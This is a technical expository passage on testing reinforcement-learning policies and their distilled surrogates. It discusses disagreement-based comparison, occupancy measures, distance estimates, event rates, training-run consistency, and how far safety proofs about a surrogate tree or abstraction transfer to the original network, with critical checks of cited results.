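Amitai and Amir's procedure compares two policies by running one and checking which action the other would choose in each state. When the actions differ, the program saves the state and runs each policy separately from there for a few steps, 10 in a highway driving task. It then returns to the saved state and continues with the first policy. After several episodes, the policies swap roles, because the policy in control determines which states come up. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same procedure.

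Amitai and Amir rank the disagreements by comparing the values of the two states reached at the end of the separate runs, where each state's value is the sum of both agents' estimates. A disagreement over whether to overtake on the left or the right therefore ranks low if the car soon ends up in the same place either way. In a study with 74 participants, people who watched videos of the highest-ranked disagreements were better at identifying the stronger of two Frogger agents than people who watched separate highlights of each agent.

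A teacher and a surrogate can take the two roles without changing the procedure, but a decision tree usually has no value estimates. The teacher's estimates could be used to rank the disagreements, though they have the blind spots already described. In a safety test, it would be better to continue both runs until the danger has passed and record any violations.

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, compare returns instead of actions. They train a second agent, the challenger, on recordings of the agent under test. They then start both agents from the same state and record a problem if the challenger earns a higher return. They make small changes to the starting states and prioritize those that lead to unfamiliar behavior, a large gap in return, or little overlap between the two agents' paths.

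In two-hour runs, the most effective type of challenger exposed an average of 2,518 problems per environment. In MountainCar, it exposed 3,752, although the two agents' average returns were almost equal (−129.8 and −128.2). Another type of challenger was a network trained by behavior cloning, much like a distilled surrogate. It did better than the original from 1,243 starting states in MountainCar and 79 in cart-pole.

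These totals overstate how many different weaknesses the agents have. In MountainCar, the 3,752 problems fell into about 58 regions of the starting states. He et al. also counted any difference in return as a problem, even reaching the goal one step later. For distillation, the surrogate would replace the challenger, and the search would look for starting states where the surrogate earns less than the teacher by more than a set margin. The search would still miss disagreements that don't affect return, such as running a stop sign on an empty road, unless it also checked for safety violations.

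### Could these states occur in use?

A search can find failures in states the surrogate will never reach, which is a serious problem for some methods. When STARLA replays a recombined episode and the agent chooses an unexpected action, the program replaces the agent's observation with the state from the recombined episode. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the two states are similar and real sensors are imperfect. Even so, a failure that depends on such a replacement is weaker evidence than one that occurs in an uninterrupted run.

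Other methods avoid the problem to different degrees. Uesato and colleagues draw starting conditions only from the environment's own distribution and use weights to estimate how often failures will happen in ordinary use. Tappler and colleagues reach every test state through legal moves from the start of the game, so the states are possible, but the agent might never choose those moves. Pranger and colleagues' method covers all states in the model, including some that the policy may never visit. However, once their model contains all of the surrogate's actions, one can calculate the probability of reaching each unsafe state from an ordinary start.

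Evaluators can reasonably disregard a failure if the surrogate cannot reach it from any realistic start, even after a plausible disturbance such as a gust of wind or a faulty sensor reading, but its absence from ordinary testing is not enough. After 3,000 episodes without a failure, the failure rate could still be close to 1 in 1,000, or about 1,000 failures in a million episodes of use.

The acceptable failure rate also depends on how much harm a failure does. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. For that company, one crash every ten million miles is still ten times too many.

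## Comparing whole trajectories and safety properties

A search for unsafe states can show where a surrogate fails, but it doesn't show how the surrogate's driving or flying compares with the teacher's over a whole episode. That comparison also matters when someone proves a surrogate is safe and wants to conclude that the teacher is safe too.

### What the occupancy measure determines

For episodes of $T$ steps, the occupancy measure, or the share of its time that a policy spends on each state-action pair, is

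$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

In discounted tasks, later steps count for less.

Suppose a car spends 4% of its time in a certain state, and 3% of its time in that state and braking. It must then brake on 75% of its visits there. The same division works for every action and every state the car visits:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho_\pi(s,a')}$$

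Two policies with the same occupancy therefore choose actions with the same probabilities in every state they visit. *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites a theorem that only one policy can have a given occupancy, but this holds only if the policy visits every state, because the formula gives 0/0 in a state it never visits. Two driving policies that never skid in testing can have identical occupancies even if one would steer out of a skid and the other would slam on the brakes.

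The division also assumes that the policies have no memory. Suppose a guard robot passes a junction twice per episode and always checks the left room first and the right room second. A second robot picks a room at random each time. Both check each room once per episode on average, so they divide their time in the same way, but the second robot leaves a room unchecked in half of its episodes.

Occupancy also determines the expected return, which is the sum of all rewards weighted by occupancy, as *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) explains. With the definition above, $J(\pi)=T\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it follows that

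$$|J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)|\le T D,\qquad D=\tfrac12\sum_{s,a}|\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_{\hat\pi}(s,a)|$$

$D$ is the total variation distance between the occupancies. If it is 0.05, the returns over 200 steps differ by at most 10 points.

However, a surrogate can earn the same return as its teacher without having a similar occupancy. The surrogate that went round the other side of the pillar took as many steps as its teacher and earned the same return, but their occupancies did not overlap, so $D$ was 1.

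Trajectory comparisons should include actions as well as states. If one robot patrols a loop clockwise and another counterclockwise, they visit the same positions equally often but move in opposite directions at each one. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation from recordings that contain no actions, also warns that matching the visited states does not ensure similar behavior. When actions are not recorded, comparing pairs of consecutive states would distinguish the two patrols.

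### Estimating the distance from recordings

In a large environment, nobody can calculate an occupancy measure exactly, and estimating it by counting visits works poorly. Ho and Ermon (2016) point out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that most state-action pairs never appear in a finite set of recordings, so their estimated occupancy is zero. Two sets of recordings from the same policy could then seem to have almost nothing in common.

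Ho and Ermon trained a classifier to distinguish the teacher's state-action pairs from the imitator's, while training the imitator to fool it. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) describes this as minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, which is zero when they are identical, along with a term that rewards randomness.

The classifier can also test a finished surrogate. With equal numbers of pairs from each policy, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of $(1+D)/2$. The surrogate that walked into the pillar had a 45% overlap with its teacher, so $D$ was 0.55 and the best possible accuracy would be 77.5%. If a classifier reaches 75% on episodes it was not trained on, $D$ is at least 0.5, apart from sampling error. But an accuracy of 50% does not prove that the policies are the same, since a better classifier might find a difference.

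Total variation ignores how far apart two states are. If a surrogate always drives 10 centimeters to the left of its teacher, the two never occupy the same position, so $D$ is 1, but the Wasserstein distance between their positions is only 10 centimeters. To use the Wasserstein distance with several variables, such as position and speed, researchers have to decide how many centimeters count as much as one kilometer per hour.

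### Rates of named events

To find out what the surrogate does differently, engineers can name events that matter and count how often each policy causes them. A distance between distributions does not provide this information. Some of these events are not failures in themselves. For example, *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) mentions a robotaxi system that braked unnecessarily hard near cyclists, which increased the risk of rear-end collisions.

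Two surrogates can have the same average number of events per episode but differ in the share of episodes with at least one event. For example, 100 hard stops in 100 episodes could mean one in every episode or all of them in a single episode. Episode length also matters, since a car that crashes at step 20 has had little time to brake. Reporting hard stops per 1,000 steps alongside the collision rate keeps early crashes from making a surrogate seem to drive more smoothly than it does.

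Small differences between the rates of rare events take many episodes to detect. If the teacher brakes hard in 2% of episodes and the surrogate in 3%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 2.4 percentage points with 1,000 episodes per policy, and from 0.6 to 1.4 with 10,000.

Rachum and colleagues instead score a policy without running it. Their behavior measure can be any function that assigns a number to a policy. In most of their examples, it is an average over a fixed set of observations. To measure tailgating, they take observations in which a car is close behind another and average the probability that the policy does not slow down.

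Scoring the teacher and surrogate on chosen observations separates how a policy acts in a situation from how often it gets into that situation. If both fail to slow down in 10% of these observations, both score 0.1. But if the surrogate gets too close to other cars twice as often, it could also tailgate twice as often. The event rate would show this difference, and the equal scores would suggest that the cause is how the surrogate gets into these situations.

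The choice of observations can make such a score misleading. Rachum and colleagues built a collision measure from six observations in which a simulated car steered or accelerated into a crash two steps later. A surrogate could avoid all six mistakes and still crash in other ways. They also warn that a policy may act arbitrarily on observations it never encounters, and that a measure designed around one policy can be inaccurate for another. For example, a test that identifies overtaking by a lane change 20 meters behind the next car would miss overtaking by a policy that changes lanes at 10 meters.

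### Consistency between training runs

Networks from separate training runs can earn similar returns and behave differently. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure this difference for a training algorithm as

$$\mathcal V=\mathbb E_{i,j}\;\mathbb E_{s\sim\mu}\big[\mathcal D\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s),\pi_j(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are policies from two runs, $\mathcal D$ is a divergence between their action probabilities, and $\mu$ pools the states that policies from all runs visit. Lower values mean more consistent behavior.

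The same formula works for a teacher and its surrogate. With equal numbers of states from each, pooled agreement is the average of teacher-state and surrogate-state agreement. The fragile surrogate from the earlier example, with scores of 99% and 71%, would get 85%. The pooled score covers states from both policies, but only the separate scores show that the errors compound.

Hussing and colleagues tested two standard algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, with ten training runs each. Returns were high, but the KL divergence between runs was very large. In a running task, one policy started with a small hop, another walked first, and a third hopped and then jumped. A new method makes the policy more random where its value estimates disagree. It reduced the divergence by a factor of about 100, with similar returns. All the policies they show from this method began with the same wide jump.

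KL divergence can fall because policies have become more random, even if their average actions are no closer. If two policies choose torques from normal distributions whose means are 1 apart, the divergence is 50 when both standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5 when both are 1. Hussing and colleagues checked for this by running the policies for 100 steps and adding up the distances between their actions, which also fell considerably.

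A weakness of adding up distances step by step is that two runners with the same gait would look very different if one were half a stride ahead. Bewley makes a similar criticism of a 2019 study that compared the outputs of a car-following controller and its rule-based copy at each point in time, even though the two could be in different states.

A constant policy would be perfectly consistent, so Hussing and colleagues recommend measuring return as well as consistency. Their results also matter for anyone who retrains a network after distilling it, because the new network may earn the same return but behave differently. The old surrogate, and any proof about it, may then no longer describe the network in use.

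### When a proof about the surrogate covers the teacher

Researchers often verify a surrogate because verifying the network takes too long. Bastani and colleagues measured how far a state in Pong can change before a policy changes its action. For their 769-node tree, this took less than 3 seconds per state. For a neural network, a specialized tool took 12 to 649 seconds on each of four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

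Bewley doubts that such an analysis of a tree reveals much about its teacher network. The method fits the tree to states that the tree itself reaches, which may not be typical of the states the network encounters. The network may also act differently from the tree in states that both visit.

One option is to use the tree as the controller, as Bastani and colleagues intended. The proof then applies to the controller in use, so it no longer matters whether the network has the same property. The proof still depends on the model of the environment. For instance, they used a linear approximation of the physics in their cart-pole task to prove that the tree keeps the pole up for the first ten time steps.

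If the network stays in control, the proof has to come with a limit on how much the two policies differ. Let $B$ be any event that depends on what happens in an episode, such as a collision, and let $d$ be the probability that two deterministic policies disagree at least once while the teacher acts. As before, an episode without a disagreement is the same whichever policy acts, so $B$ happens to both or to neither. It follows that

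$$|\Pr_\pi(B)-\Pr_{\hat\pi}(B)|\;\le\; d\;\le\; Te$$

where $e$ is the disagreement rate in the teacher's states. The second step adds up the chances of a disagreement at each time step.

If a proof shows that a tree never crashes, and the network's actions differ from the tree's in 2% of episodes, the network crashes in at most 2% of episodes. This guarantee for the network is statistical rather than absolute, and it holds only for the distribution of starting states used to measure $d$.

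Estimating $d$ requires episodes in which the teacher acts, and one could count the teacher's crashes in those episodes instead. If the tree never crashes, every episode in which the teacher crashes must contain a disagreement, so counting crashes gives a limit at least as tight as counting disagreements. The advantage of $d$ is that it covers every possible event, including those nobody thought to count.

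### Verified drones and simulated networks

Farooq and Iqbal tried to transfer safety properties from trees to networks. In their main experiment, five simulated drones search a 20-by-20 grid for three targets in episodes of up to 200 steps. They translated the distilled trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a random process is to satisfy a given property.

They checked 18 properties, and the model met the required threshold for 16, including all five safety properties. The two failures were capturing all the targets in time and dividing up roles among the drones. They then ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and reported results for six of the 18 properties:

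| Property | Required | Tree model | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Minimum separation kept throughout | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

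On the three safety properties in the table, the tree model and the networks differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. Farooq and Iqbal describe these differences as within the 95% confidence intervals, but each is larger than its margin of error (for separation, 0.6 points against 0.29), so the differences are small but probably real. In all six rows, the tree model's figures are more pessimistic than the networks', which is the safer direction for an error.

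The agreement score cannot explain why the results are so close. Each tree agrees with its network in 97.9% of test states, so $e$ is 0.021, and over 200 steps

$$Te = 200\times0.021 = 4.2$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so this bound gives no information. Farooq and Iqbal derive it and call it vacuous. The bound is even looser, at 21, for a property of the whole team, because a disagreement by any of the five drones can change the episode.

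If disagreements were independent across steps, a single drone's tree would match its network throughout only 1.4% of 200-step episodes. The tree model has a collision rate of 0.3%, but to guarantee that the networks also meet the 1% limit, each tree would need to agree with its network in at least 99.9993% of states.

The simulation supports the conclusion without the trees. A collision rate of 0.2% means about 20 episodes in 10,000, and the upper end of the 95% interval is about 0.3%, well below the limit. Farooq and Iqbal report no simulation of the networks for the other two safety properties, avoiding deadlock and staying in communication range. The evidence for these properties comes from the trees, and the agreement score is too low to show that the networks have them too.

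Farooq and Iqbal report that only 7% of the disagreements between the trees and the networks occur when a drone is within two cells of another, and they suggest that safety therefore transfers well. But they don't say how often drones are that close. If drones are that close 2% of the time, the trees disagree with the networks in about 7% of those states, more than three times the overall rate.

The figures for the trees are not strictly proven either. PRISM checked a model in which the trees sometimes take a random action, to reflect the mix of teacher actions in each leaf. The model also represents neighboring drones by movement probabilities estimated from 1,000 episodes. Farooq and Iqbal say they do not claim guaranteed upper bounds, but they calculate that estimation errors could add at most 1.68 percentage points to the collision probability for seven drones. They wrongly conclude that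 the total would stay below 1%, when the added error alone could exceed that.

Two of the 18 results also seem to contradict each other. One property requires at least a 70% chance of capturing three or more targets, and another requires at least a 50% chance of capturing all of them within 200 steps. There are only three targets, and the paper evaluates both properties over 200 steps, so they appear to describe the same event. Yet the paper counts the first as satisfied and reports a probability of 43.8% for the second. This does not affect the safety results directly, but it is a reason to check the definitions before relying on the total of 16.

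### Abstractions with formal distance guarantees

Some methods provide formal guarantees about a simplified model, but these relate the model to the real system rather than a surrogate policy to its teacher. For example, *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) covers policies trained on a simplified model of a machine. In the full system, a lower-level controller carries out the policy's commands. The theorem gives a minimum probability that the full system stays safe for a set number of steps. It assumes limits on how far the controller deviates from the commands and on how much the commands change from step to step. A stricter safety requirement in the simplified model can allow for the difference between the two systems.

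*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) presents a method that learns the simplified model and the surrogate together. The method groups the environment's states into a limited number of discrete states, learns the probabilities of moving between them, and distills the network into a policy that acts on the discrete states. A model checker can then calculate the probability that this policy reaches an unsafe state in the learned model.

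The error in that probability depends on $L$, the average total variation distance between the model's predictions for the next discrete state and what happens in the real environment. Averaged over the state-action pairs that the distilled policy produces, the error is at most

$$\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}$$

The probability is discounted, so a failure far in the future counts for less. The guarantee assumes that the environment keeps returning to the same set of states, which episodic tasks do by restarting. It also assumes that no discrete state includes both safe and unsafe real states. A version of the guarantee for returns also requires bounded rewards.

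Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, applied an improved version to five control tasks. The distilled policies recovered the performance of the original networks, but the bounds were still too loose to use. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound multiplies any prediction error by 99. The reported limit on $L$ was 0.40 for cart-pole and 0.13 for LunarLander, which gives bounds of about 40 and 13. An error in a probability cannot exceed 1, so neither bound limits it.

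Part of the problem is the estimate of $L$, which averages one minus the probability that the model gave to the state that came next. If two next states are equally likely, even a perfect model scores 0.5. A better estimate could therefore tighten the bound without any change to the policy. But to bring the bound down to 0.01 for cart-pole, the estimate would have to be about 4,000 times smaller.

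Delgrange and colleagues make clear that even a tight bound would apply only to the distilled policy. Extending the result to the original network would require limiting how often the two disagree or testing the network itself.
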